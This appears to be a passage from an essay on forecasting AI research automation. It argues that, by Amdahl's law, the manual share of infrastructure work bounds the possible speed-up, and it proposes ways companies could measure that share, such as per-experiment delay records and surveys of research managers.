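None of these models estimates the share of elapsed time that AI research loses to manual infrastructure work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a shortage of human labour, but the example they give is AI's lack of research taste. Whitfill and Wu count compute only once it is available. Lifland and colleagues forecast the automation of research and white-collar work, so their dates don't depend on estimating how long people spend installing servers.

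Amdahl's law can give almost any estimate of the speed-up unless the share of work that stays manual is known. A manual share of 20% limits the speed-up to five times, while a share of 0.1% allows a thousand times. The share probably also varies between projects. It may be close to zero for a small experiment on an existing cluster and much larger for the first run on new hardware.

Companies could measure how much unautomated work slows their AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies distribute compute and how much research spending goes on capital instead of labour. They also note that data remain limited on how well AI helps to monitor and troubleshoot training runs. Timesheets could overstate the delay from a broken cluster, though, if researchers did equally useful work while waiting.

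A better record would follow the project and show, for each experiment, when the researchers were ready to start, when enough working machines became available, and what caused any gap between the two. The cause might be a shortage of chips, a missing approval, a software fault or a repair. A gap would count towards the manual share only if it delayed the final result and physical work or informal coordination had caused it.

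Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to learn how well labour and compute replace each other. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. They could also ask how much more progress the same teams would make if every new cluster started running a month earlier.
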